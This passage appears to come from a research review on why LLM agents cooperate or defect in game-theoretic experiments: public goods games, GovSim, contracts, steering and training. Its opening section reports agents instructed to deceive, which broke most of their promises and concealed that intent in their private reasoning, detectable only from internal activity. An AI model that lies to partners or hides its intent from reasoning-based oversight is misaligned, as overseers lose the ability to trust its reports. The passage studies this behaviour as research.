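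*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compares what agents told each other, what they wrote privately and what happened inside the model. Copies of Gemma 3 12B played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which one action in ten flipped at random. Some agents were instructed to maximise their payoff, some to be benevolent and some to deceive.

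The first two kinds of agent almost always kept a promise to cooperate, while deceptive agents broke 84% of theirs. Payoff-maximising agents also became more forgiving when players could send messages. Their chance of returning to cooperation after both players had defected rose from 9% to 22%, probably because a player could explain that a defection had been an accident.

The researchers tested whether they could detect lies from an agent's private reasoning. They looked at 1,261 rounds in which a deceptive agent promised to cooperate but the recorded action was defection. In 25 of these rounds, the agent had chosen to cooperate, but chance had flipped its action. The researchers trained simple classifiers to separate these honest cases from the lies. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a lie above an honest case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

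| What the classifier used | Score |
|---|---|
| Words in the private reasoning | 0.50 |
| Words in the message | 0.65 |
| Facts in the prompt and past play | 0.76 |
| Activity inside the model | 1.00 |

Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that the model represents its deceptive intent internally but hides it in its private reasoning. The evidence for the internal representation is weaker than the classifier's perfect score suggests. They recorded the model's activity as it stated its action, so the classifier may only have detected that the model was about to write the word "defect". To show that the model had planned the lie, they would need to find the signal earlier, for instance while the model was writing its promise.

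The score of 0.50 for private reasoning is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.65. The classifier counted words and pairs of words, and its training data included only 25 honest cases. A person reading the same text might have done better.

The agents also played a four-player game in which they either cleaned a shared resource or harvested apples. A deceptive agent playing with three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points a round without messages and 7.13 with messages, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. An agent can stop cooperating with a liar in the two-player game, but in the group it can't stop cleaning without also hurting everyone else.

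Messages lowered the total in mixed groups of benevolent and payoff-maximising agents, because the agents contributed too much cleaning and left apples unpicked.

### Changing a model's internal activity

The strongest evidence about causes comes from experiments that change a model's internal computation while keeping its prompt the same. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Llama 3.1 8B in the dictator game.

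The experiment began with two prompts that differed in a single word, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Llama gave 49.1% of its money with the "generous" prompt and 22.1% with the "selfish" one. With neither word it gave 46.4%, close to the amount it gave with the "generous" prompt.

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. They kept only features whose activity differed between the two prompts and differed in the same direction across eight further pairs with other wordings and amounts. From these they selected the 2,048 with the strongest link, about 0.02% of all the features.

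To find out what these features do, Zhang and colleagues checked when the features were active on other tasks. They labelled 327 of them "System 1" because they were relatively more active on quick judgements, such as whether a sentence is positive, and 328 "System 2" because they were relatively more active on problems with several steps, such as school mathematics. The rest were ambiguous or too rarely active to classify.

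The main test replaced the activity of chosen features under the generous prompt with their activity under the selfish prompt. This cut giving by 10.3 percentage points when the replaced features were System 2 features, 1.0 point when they were System 1 features, and 0.6 points when they were an equal number of unclassified features. The reverse replacement, under the selfish prompt, raised giving in a similar pattern.

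The prompt and the model's weights stayed the same, so these features must influence how much Llama gives. But the System 2 features changed giving by little more than a third of the 27-point difference between the two prompts, so they don't account for all of it.

A sceptic could say that the features only represent obedience to the words "generous" and "selfish". Zhang and colleagues addressed this by using a prompt with neither word. They combined the differences in the labelled features into a direction **f** and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state **h**:

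$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{f}$$

A positive α should make the model more generous and a negative α more selfish. This happened in the dictator game, and the same direction also raised contributions in a public goods game when α was positive and lowered them when it was negative. In a trust game, where the model invests money that a partner may or may not return, the average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with α = 1 and fell to 2.8% with α = −1. The answers to three short arithmetic puzzles barely changed, so the method wasn't just raising or lowering every number.

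This suggests that Llama uses some of the same internal features in games with different rules. The rules and wording may still determine how active those features are, so Llama doesn't necessarily have a fixed level of altruism.

Llama's features linked to words such as "split" and "equal" were mostly System 2 features, while those linked to self-interest appeared in both the System 1 and System 2 groups. If the labels mean what they seem to, the features Llama uses for multi-step problems support fairness as well as self-interest, which complicates the idea that deliberation makes a model selfish. Zhang and colleagues caution that the labels are only descriptive and don't show that the model thinks in two ways, as people are said to.

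Zhang and colleagues did not ask Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to reason. They calculated its gift from the probabilities of the next word, before it could write out any steps. Taking the same measurements in a reasoning model before and after it writes out its reasoning could show whether doing so weakens the features that favour giving.

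## Experiments that change the instructions, the payoffs or the rules

Zhang and colleagues made Llama more or less generous by altering its internal activity. Other researchers change only the model's instructions, the payoffs or the rules of the game. A change that restores cooperation gives a clue to what was missing, but the clue is often ambiguous because one change can supply a motive, a plan and a hint about what the researchers want.

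### Three changes to the task where helping is free

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes in their ten-agent company, one at a time:

- With the bonus, an agent earned $1,000 for each piece of information it truthfully sent to a teammate that didn't already have it. That is 10% of the value of a task.
- With the protocol, three extra lines told agents to ask the holders for every piece they need, send pieces to whoever requests them, and submit each task as soon as it is ready.
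- With limited visibility, agents no longer saw one another's revenue, the public system messages or their own earlier private thoughts.

The table shows the average number of tasks each team completed.

| Model | No change | Bonus | Protocol | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 162.8 | 164.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 125.8 | 139.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 123.0 | 128.8 | 133.0 |
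| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 137.3 | 166.4 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 137.3 | 156.8 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 68.2 | 75.0 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 100.0 | 62.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 14.2 | 19.4 | 25.2 |

#### What the bonus says about o3's motives

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but o3's agents did not act as if they cared only about their own revenue. With the bonus, a purely selfish agent should answer every request, because each new piece it sends earns $1,000 at no cost. The o3 agents answered only 68.6% of requests, up from 60.1% without the bonus.

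Pipeline efficiency changed more, rising from 44.6% to 77.4%. The bonus pays nothing extra for submitting a task, so selfishness can't explain this improvement. o3's agents also needed fewer than half as many messages per task, which may have made it easier for them to notice when a task was complete.

The bonus could have worked for several reasons other than selfishness. Agents could infer from it that the designers wanted them to share, which would correct any impression that they were in a contest. If each agent was waiting for another to share first, the bonus gave it a reason to stop waiting. An agent trying to maximise the system's revenue may also have counted the bonuses as part of that revenue.

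Still, motive was probably part of o3's problem. The protocol specified exactly what the o3 agents should do, including sending what others requested, but they completed only 62.8 tasks. They answered 56.5% of requests, no more than before. Paying the agents helped much more than giving them explicit instructions.

The 10% bonus is also more expensive than it looks, because a new task initially lacks 3.6 pieces on average. Even allowing for pieces that spread during the run, 100 finished tasks require about 300 transfers. For o3's team, that comes to at least $300,000 in bonuses, against $656,000 in extra revenue. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents would have collected over $400,000 in bonuses for completing about two more tasks.

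#### Unwilling or unable

GPT-5-mini's output doubled with the protocol. Yadav and colleagues had classed the model as unwilling to share, but when they discuss the protocol, they describe the model as limited by competence.

The result fits both descriptions. The protocol's second line orders agents to share, so an agent that had been withholding information might obey it. An agent that was trying to help but lacked a good routine would also do better once it had one. Testing each line separately would show which instruction mattered, but might not show which kind of agent was being tested, because the order to share could help both.

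A clear routine wasn't enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model shared information well but was poor at asking for it, a problem the routine's first line addresses directly. Its output rose only from 62.2 tasks to 75.0, so it probably had trouble carrying out the plan as well as forming it.

DeepSeek-R1's gain may be smaller than it looks. Elsewhere the paper gives its usual total as 156.4 tasks, and if that figure is closer to the true one, the protocol added only about ten tasks.

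#### Hiding the other agents' revenue

Limited visibility helped o3-mini more than either of the other changes did, and it doubled GPT-4.1-mini's small output. Yadav and colleagues suggest that comparisons with teammates had made these models defensive or competitive, but o3-mini's private thoughts contained almost no competitive language. Removing the information also shortened the prompt, which may explain the improvement, because both models had shown signs of losing track of long histories.

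Claude Sonnet 4 completed 112.2 (±21.9) tasks instead of 132.0 (±9.6). The researchers think strong cooperators may use public information to coordinate. That is plausible, but the margins of error overlap, so the drop could be due to chance.

### Four ways to make contributing pay

Tewolde and colleagues studied the harder case, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff. Recent models nearly always defected in one-shot games without added rules, but the researchers also tested four kinds of rules that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player.

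In this public goods game, three players start with 1 point each, and each contributed point returns half a point to every player. Everyone ends with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A lone free-rider ends with 2, and the two contributors end with 1 each.

The simplest change is repetition. The same three players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, so they can expect five rounds in total, counting the current one. Suppose all three contribute until someone free-rides, after which they keep their points for good. A player that always contributes expects 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 points. A player that free-rides at once gets 2 points, then 1 in each of the four further rounds it can expect, for a total of 6. If δ is the probability of another round, contributing pays as long as

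$$\frac{1.5}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 2 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to } \delta \ge 0.5$$

With reputation, players meet new partners at random every round but can see what those partners did in the last three rounds. A player that free-rides on two contributors gains half a point. If its next partners see this and keep their points, it gets at most 1 point in that round instead of the 1.5 it could have had.

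Partners who punish by keeping then have a round of keeping on their own records, which a stranger may mistake for free-riding. The researchers therefore also tested a fuller version that shows the histories of a partner's earlier partners.

Mediation adds a mediator that plays for anyone who delegates the decision to it, following a rule that everyone can read. A good rule is to contribute if all three players delegate and otherwise to keep the delegators' points. Each player then gets 1.5 points if all three delegate, but only 1 if one stays out and keeps its point. Under this rule, delegating never earns fewer points than staying out. A mediator that always contributes would fail, because a player could get 2 points by staying out and keeping its point, while the other two got 1.

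Contracts attach payments to actions and take effect only if every player signs. Suppose a contract requires anyone who keeps a point to pay 1 point, split between the other two players. A lone free-rider then ends with 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the two contributors end with 1.5 each. Contributing becomes the dominant strategy because, whatever the others do, a player gains half a point by keeping the point but loses 1 point in the payment.

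The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, and the players voted for as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most votes took effect.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four approaches allow full cooperation in equilibrium, but universal defection remains an equilibrium. For example, if all the other players refuse to sign a good contract, a player that signs alone changes nothing. Theory therefore doesn't determine which approach will work best with real models.

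### Contracts and mediation worked best

The researchers tested every combination of six models in four social dilemmas, repeating each combination three times. They then simulated selection for payoff, starting with equal shares of all six models and letting higher earners become more common.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved, where 0% is what they earn if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate.

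| Rule | Four games, equal shares | Four games, after selection | Public goods game, equal shares | Public goods game, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation, own record | 32% | – | 17% | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | – | 10% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

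Contracts had the largest advantage in the public goods game, where 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as profitable as keeping the point, whatever the other players did. Many of the proposed mediators were worse, especially those from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Even a good mediator works only if all three players delegate to it, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did not.

A contract can produce cooperation and still leave one player badly off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, although it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by refusing to sign and keeping its point. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's average has a wide margin of error (±0.62), but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

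Repetition helped much less in the public goods game than in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where it secured 77% of the possible gain. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often free-rode in the first round, even though they had been told the game was likely to continue. In a group of three, players also can't retaliate against a free-rider without hurting the other contributor.

#### Why changing partners weakened cooperation

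Cooperation fell sharply when players faced new partners every round, partly because one uncooperative player can then affect many others. If one in six members of a large population always free-rides, a player's two random partners include at least one free-rider about 31% of the time. In fixed groups, three cooperative players can stay together and avoid free-riders.

In the public goods game with reputation, all the models except the Gemini models free-rode in 50% to 100% of first rounds, and those choices then went on their records.

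The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, so defection spread.

Cooperation was slightly lower when players had the fuller record, even though the extra information should help them distinguish punishment from free-riding. The models may have had trouble interpreting nested histories of who had played whom. They expressed uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their explanations in the reputation condition.

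CoopEval showed players only the last three rounds. In the repeated games that Liu and colleagues ran, longer histories often reduced cooperation. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, amplifies this effect. Repetition may therefore do less to encourage cooperation among agents that remember every round.

#### What happens under selection for payoff

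Selection favoured defectors in the plain games but cooperators when repetition, mediation or contracts were added. In those games, models that could establish cooperation with one another earned more, so they became more common and met each other more often. Tewolde and colleagues did not run this simulation for reputation, because payoffs in the reputation games depend on who has met whom.

Selection changed only the models' shares of the population, and the models themselves didn't learn anything. A final figure near 100% therefore means at least some of the six models cooperate almost perfectly with one another. In the repeated public goods game, Claude and the two Gemini versions could earn almost the full 1.5 points in the final population, while GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B earned 1.2 to 1.3.

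The simulation also didn't introduce new free-riders after cooperation had taken over. When everyone cooperates, a model that always contributes earns as much as one that would punish free-riding, so selection doesn't preserve the models that would punish. A population that looks stable could therefore lose them and become easy to exploit.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Changing a prompt is easier than changing the rules. In GovSim, where five agents share a lake, Piatti and colleagues tested universalisation, an idea from moral philosophy in which someone decides whether an action is acceptable by asking, "What if everybody does that?"

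The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. In cases that had not lasted the full year without it, the sentence raised average survival by four months, each agent's total catch by 29 tons, and efficiency by 24 percentage points.

This sentence invites moral reflection, but it also gives the sustainable amount, so an agent no longer has to work out how much the group can take. Many models were bad at that calculation. Piatti and colleagues tested models separately on calculating the limit from their beliefs about the others, and the scores explained 82% of the variation in survival time. Stronger models may just do better on both measures, but the result fits the view that agents needed information.

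*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* repeated the lake experiment with three runs per model. An agent can catch at most 120 tons over the year if the group uses the lake perfectly.

| Model | Months survived, before → after | Tons per agent, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 → 12 | 20 → 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 → 12 | 29 → 89 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 → 12 | 23 → 74 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 → 6.7 | 27 → 51 |
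| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 33 → 20 |
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 71 → 116 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 → 12 | 120 → 120 |

GPT-4o's result is the most informative. Its agents already kept the lake's fish from running out but caught far less than they safely could. With the added sentence, they caught 63% more. An appeal to restraint should have lowered their catch or left it unchanged, so the sentence must have helped by showing how much they could safely catch.

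Models could also learn the limit from teammates. When one GPT-4o-mini agent shared the lake with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it took too much in the first month but cut back after they proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and the lake lasted all year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake survived in only one run in three. With three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, it collapsed almost at once, usually before the group could talk.

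Changing the story also helped. In a mathematically equivalent version, housemates had to remove rubbish before it made their home unliveable. GPT-4o-mini and most of the other models that had quickly emptied the lake lasted the full year in this version, without any universalisation prompt. Agents sometimes discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, though they had never discussed this at the lake. Their early failures there evidently didn't come from a fixed tendency to disregard the group's interests.

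This prompt seems less likely to work in a one-shot public goods game, because the rules already state what happens if everyone contributes or nobody does, and a selfish player still gains by keeping its points. The prompt would have to change the model's goals, and GovSim provides little evidence that it does.

### Training models to cooperate

Developers can also train cooperation into a model, so that it doesn't depend on a particular prompt. A simple method is to reward every agent for the group's total earnings. In a public goods game, this removes the dilemma during training, because each contribution raises the total.

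The same training can leave a model open to exploitation. In Li and Shirado's four-player game, an agent that values only the group's total would keep contributing even if nobody else did. It would end each round with 50 points, while each free-rider would have 150.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by using Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions influence its partner's later behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with eight random seeds and ran 256 games per seed for each pairing.

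In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents earned close to the cooperative payoff with copies of themselves and with a program that always cooperates, but they defected against a program that always defects. In an item-division game that allowed players to talk, they cooperated with agents trained on the total reward and avoided exploitation by agents trained on their own reward.

Their behaviour with the always-cooperating program is encouraging, because a selfish agent could have exploited that program without risking retaliation. But these were two-player games, in which retaliation affects only the partner that provoked it, so the results don't show that the method would work in a public goods game.

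*Avalon-M1* (2026) shows that cooperation can break down while a model is being trained on collective rewards. The researchers tested a smaller version of their model, Avalon-M1-Mini, at intervals during training. Its contributions in a public goods game peaked at step 100, collapsed at step 150 and had only partly recovered by step 200. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

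The punishment results suggest that the model could still cooperate at step 150 but no longer did so reliably without enforcement. In a stag hunt, where the best outcome requires everyone to take a risk together, the model chose the risky option less and less often after step 100, and its reasoning referred more to the safety of the guaranteed payoff. A model can evidently become more cautious even while its training rewards the group's success.

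Cooperation also didn't extend across teams in a two-team game. Avalon-M1-Mini largely stopped spending tokens to harm the other team after step 100, but it kept most of the tokens it saved or gave them to its own team. The pool that benefited all eight agents never received more than 1% of the tokens. Rewarding a group's success may therefore teach a model to favour its own group over a wider one.

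### What each remedy depends on

A bonus or a protocol requires a designer who controls the agents' instructions or payoffs, as a company running its own team of agents does. But the designer also needs to know what counts as good behaviour. In Yadav and colleagues' company, software could check that each shared piece was true and new. Without that check, a payment per message would encourage agents to send useless ones. Similarly, a universalisation prompt like the one in GovSim requires someone to know the sustainable limit in advance.

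Agents with different owners have no common designer, so mediation can work between them only if every owner trusts the mediator to follow its published rule. Contracts need someone to observe what each player did and enforce the payments, and the players must have something of value to transfer. Repetition needs no authority, but the partners must stay together and not know which round will be the last. Reputation requires accurate records and stable identities, because an agent that can return under a new name can escape a bad record.

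Training depends on the developer and affects only that developer's models. Tewolde and colleagues raise this as a drawback of moral fine-tuning, because a less scrupulous developer could release a model that exploits the others. A model trained to cooperate conditionally is safer against exploitative models than one trained to maximise the group's total payoff. It may still do badly if it can't identify free-riders or can't respond to them without hurting the rest of the group.

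These approaches could also help where sharing is free. In Yadav and colleagues' company, for example, agents could sign a contract under which whoever requests a piece pays the sender $1,000. A task that needs four pieces from others would still earn the requester $6,000 after these payments, and agents that both sent and received pieces would recover much of what they paid. Like the bonus, the contract would give o3's agents a private reason to share, but the designer wouldn't have to fund it. These agents also tried to bargain, and a fixed price would leave them nothing to gain by waiting for a better offer.

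## The competing explanations set against the evidence

A bonus for sharing, a clearer protocol and a binding contract each remedy a different problem, so choosing among them requires some idea of why models fail to cooperate. There are at least seven possible explanations, and several can be true at once. An explanation that fits one-shot games well may not fit games in which helping doesn't reduce the helper's own payoff.

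### The model solves the game as written

Keeping the endowment is the dominant strategy in a one-shot public goods game, and a model that reasons better is more likely to find it. If this is the full explanation, ordinary models cooperated partly by mistake, and better reasoners should defect in one-shot games but cooperate whenever the rules make cooperation more profitable.

Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models almost always defected in the plain games but cooperated far more often once contracts or repetition made cooperation worthwhile.

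The explanation that models defect because they find the dominant strategy fails where helping is free. Yadav and colleagues told every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue, so an agent that reasoned correctly would send whatever its teammates asked for rather than withhold it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a milder exception. With extended thinking, it still contributed in 93 of 100 trials run by Li and Shirado. Their prompt set no goal, so Claude may have found the dominant strategy but pursued a goal other than points.

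Small models often don't solve the game. *Coopshift* covers 21 saved versions of open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. In one test, each model received a scripted record of past play and made a single choice. One prompt stated that this was the last round. The other gave a 99% chance of another round and instructed the model to maximise its long-run points.

A player who wants points should contribute nothing in the last round, but the models contributed 73.7% of the time in that round, compared with 73.2% when more rounds would probably follow. In a related test, showing models the real record of earlier rounds lowered their last-round contributions by 12 to 16 percentage points on average, although the effect varied widely between model families. The record doesn't change which choice earns more in the last round, so these models were reacting to how others had behaved.

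Larger models from 2024 also had trouble reaching an equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs and neutral option names. Qwen2.5-72B's choices came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games and Llama-3-70B's in none. So this explanation fits recent models much better than the ones that produced many of the original results.

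### Reasoning training carries over a contest mindset

Li and Shirado trace some reasoning techniques back to programs built to beat experts at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They suggest that reasoning models may have inherited a zero-sum mindset, but they don't test the idea. A more general explanation is that developers reward reasoning models for getting their own answers right and rarely for helping others.

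Unlike the dominant strategy, this could explain why o3's agents bargained over information they could share without loss. If this explanation is right, cooperation should fall during the stages of training that reward correct answers.

*Coopshift* tests this explanation directly by following the same model through successive stages of training. The result that fits the explanation best comes from DeepSeekMath-7B. Copies of this model played a public goods game for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds. They contributed in about 36% of decisions before reinforcement learning on maths problems and in about 4% afterwards.

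But the same training had little effect in another game, where joining a project gives the highest payoff if enough others join. Cooperation there fell from about 82% to 75%. A model that had learned to treat every game as a contest should have relied less on others in both games. DeepSeekMath mostly stopped cooperating where it lowered its own payoff, as a model would if it had simply become better at the game.

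Nemotron-Cascade-8B fits the explanation less well. Nvidia released a version of the model after each training stage, including separate stages of reinforcement learning on maths, programming and software repair. The table shows average cooperation across five games.

| Latest training stage | One-shot | Repeated, up to 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | 55.9% | 38.6% |
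| Following instructions | 67.1% | 53.1% |
| Maths | 65.8% | 54.2% |
| Programming | 61.4% | 53.4% |
| Software repair | 62.4% | 52.0% |

Rewarding correct maths answers left cooperation almost unchanged. One-shot cooperation fell by about 4 points after the programming stage, but it rose by more than that during instruction training, when Nvidia rewarded the model for meeting explicit constraints on its responses.

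Rewarding individuals can't be the only reason contributions fall. In *Avalon-M1*, training rewarded only the group, yet public goods contributions still fell from 81% of the endowment to 31% before recovering to 50–53%, about their level early in training.

The agents did become less hostile to a rival team, which fits the idea that group rewards reduce competitiveness. But there was no comparison model trained on the same tasks with individual rewards, so it's unclear how much of either change came from sharing the reward.

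### The model recognises a familiar game or script

Textbooks, papers and websites discuss the prisoner's dilemma at length, so a model may recognise the game and repeat what it has learned to do there. It could also apply a familiar script to a situation the script doesn't fit, as o3 seems to have done with bargaining. In either case, names and wording should affect the model's choices more than payoffs do.

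Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this by changing the wording of a 50-round prisoner's dilemma one step at a time. They asked four models to give only an action, with no reasoning. In the original version, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B defected in 98% of rounds.

Neither removing a sentence that revealed the equilibrium nor rescaling the payoffs made much difference. But when the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models cooperated only 36–52% of the time. In six random social dilemmas with the same neutral labels, they cooperated 0–39% of the time.

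Llama-3-8B changed in the opposite direction. When the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task, without naming the prisoner's dilemma, its cooperation rate rose from 2% to an average of 51%, though runs varied widely. Its defection in the original game therefore wasn't a considered response to the payoffs.

These results are the strongest support for the recognition explanation, but they also expose a weakness in it. The name of the game led one model to defect, while the word "Cooperate" led three others to cooperate. To predict whether a model that recognizes a game will cooperate, we also need to know what it learned to do in that game.

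Wording can't explain all the results either. Li and Shirado's prompt never used the words "cooperate" or "defect", and GPT-4o still contributed 96% of the time. CoopEval also used neutral codes, but recent models defected. The models may have recognised the payoffs without the usual names, or they may have worked out the answer. Testing them on a payoff table that appears in no textbook would help distinguish the two.

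The evidence for an imported bargaining script comes mostly from o3. When software made the requests, o3-mini did about as badly without the bargaining language.

### Deliberation overrides a cooperative first response

This explanation comes from research on people. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, found that people who decided faster in a public goods game contributed more. Fast and slow deciders may differ in other ways, so the researchers also controlled how long people took to decide. People who had to choose within ten seconds gave more than people who had to wait at least ten. The researchers concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection can make them more selfish.

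Later attempts to confirm this had mixed results. Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) pooled 21 new experiments in a Registered Replication Report, for which the laboratories committed to a method in advance. People under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, which is practically no difference.

The original analysis had left out participants who didn't keep to their time limit. When Bouwmeester and colleagues did the same, people under time pressure contributed 10.37 points more than the other group. But this excluded about two-thirds of the time-pressure group, who had answered too late, and only 7.5% of the other group, who had answered too early. The people left in the time-pressure group were the quick ones. People who find the choice easy may be both quicker and more generous, so the difference doesn't show that time pressure made anyone give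 more.

Meta-analyses also disagree. Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) combined 67 studies and found 17.3% more cooperation when researchers encouraged intuition, but only where cooperating couldn't benefit the player later. Kvarven and colleagues (2020), in *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, combined 82 experiments and found a much smaller effect, with no clear effect left after excluding six experiments that asked people to rely on emotion.

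#### Why the comparison with models is loose

The evidence that deliberation lowers cooperation is better for models than for people in one respect. Researchers can make the same model answer with or without written reasoning steps, and they don't have to exclude most of one group for answering too slowly.

GPT-4o's fall in cooperation from 96% to about a third is the result that fits best. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a similar fall in their three larger models. The distances they report imply that step-by-step reasoning cut cooperation in the named prisoner's dilemma from 100% to roughly 0% for Llama-3-70B, 15% for Qwen2.5-72B and 22% for Qwen2.5-32B.

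But a model's immediate answer isn't an intuition in the human sense. The model does a similar amount of computation for each word, whether that word is part of its reasoning or its final choice. Li and Shirado suggest that the model learned to give a generous first answer when its developer trained it on human feedback, much as children learn social norms.

*Coopshift* offers some support for this explanation. In one-shot public goods games, models cooperated 8.6 points more on average after a final stage of training on preferences or rewards than after learning from example answers alone. In repeated games, the average difference disappeared. The models gave a reason before each choice, so the result isn't a clean measure of their first response.

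The order of events inside a model doesn't match the theory well either. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens, a method that turns the activity after each layer of a network into a prediction of the next word. In Llama-3-8B, the first 24 of 32 layers favoured "Defect". A lean towards cooperation appeared only near the end, where the probability of "Cooperate" rose to 95% before the last layer reduced it to 39%. But depth in a network isn't the same as time spent deliberating, and a prediction read from an early layer may not mean much.

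Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also say that the last layer's output matches how much each model cooperates when it reasons step by step, but their own results contradict this. Llama-3-70B had the highest last-layer probability of cooperating, at 82%, yet it almost always defected after reasoning.

Models can defect without deliberating, which is the clearest evidence against the explanation that deliberation causes defection. Gemini 3 Flash defected in CoopEval with its reasoning turned off. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B also cooperated less as it saw more past rounds, even without written reasoning. The decline was erratic, and with 40 rounds visible, cooperation averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across runs.

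### The developer's later training sets a disposition

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on example answers, human preferences and problems with checkable solutions. The developer's choices in this training could make the model more or less cooperative, regardless of how well it reasons. If so, models from the same developer should cooperate about as much as each other, and turning reasoning on should change little.

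Claude fits the disposition explanation best, since extended thinking barely affected how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated. Affonso also found that a disposition can extend beyond social dilemmas. On an index of trust, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66, similar to their cooperation rates. But cooperative models didn't make lower demands when they bargained, so the disposition isn't general kindness.

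Affonso's comparison of developers can't show which part of training matters. *Coopshift* is more useful here because it compares training stages within each of seven model families. The table shows its results for the repeated public goods game, averaged across four marginal returns.

| Model family | Text prediction only | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
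| OLMo-3-7B | 10% | 7% | 13% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| InternLM2-7B | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Zephyr-7B | 48% | 54% | 89% |

The final training stage raised contributions in three model families and lowered them in four. Zephyr's rose by 35 points, while DeepSeekMath's fell by 32.

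The first column is harder to interpret because the steep falls from 98–100% may not be a loss of generosity. Before its later training, SmolLM2 contributed almost every time, but it also nearly always made the lowest possible claim in the traveler's dilemma, which is the most competitive choice because the player who claims less gets a bonus. A model that mostly picked the first option on a list would produce both results.

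Differences between model families accounted for 91% of the variation in how training on example answers changed public goods contributions. The payoffs and other settings accounted for the rest. This supports the idea that the developer's recipe matters, but the seven recipes differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Nemotron's rise during instruction training suggests that cooperation can change without the developer intending it.

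A fixed disposition can't explain why the same model behaves so differently from one game to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually cooperated in Affonso's games and almost never did in CoopEval's. The models o3 and o3-mini also performed very differently in Yadav and colleagues' simulated company, although both come from OpenAI. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that the late lean towards cooperation exists in a model before instruction training, which only strengthens or weakens it.

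The disposition explanation also risks becoming a label for whatever a model does. To be testable, it has to predict something new, such as whether a model that ranks high in cooperation in one set of games will also rank high in another set with the same instructions.

### The model is willing but can't carry it out

Cooperation often takes skill. An agent has to ask for the right things, keep track of promises and work out what its partners know. If agents fail to cooperate because they lack these skills, teams should fail even when everyone has the same goal, and clearer procedures should help more than payments.

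The coding experiments fit this explanation best, because pairs of capable agents with a shared goal did much worse than one agent working alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash's behavior in Yadav and colleagues' company experiment also fits, since it shared well but was poor at asking.

o3 fits worst, because payments helped it more than instructions did, which points to a problem of motive.

Lack of skill also can't explain why models fail to cooperate in one-shot public goods games, because they only have to choose between two options.

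It can be hard to tell whether agents lack willingness or skill when each waits for the group. In one *Avalon-M1* scenario, eight crew members are running out of breathing gas, and two must leave for the others to survive. In nearly all runs, enough agents left in time. In two of the 30 runs at the end of training, the crew drew lots, but most of those chosen didn't go and nobody replaced them, so the gas ran out.

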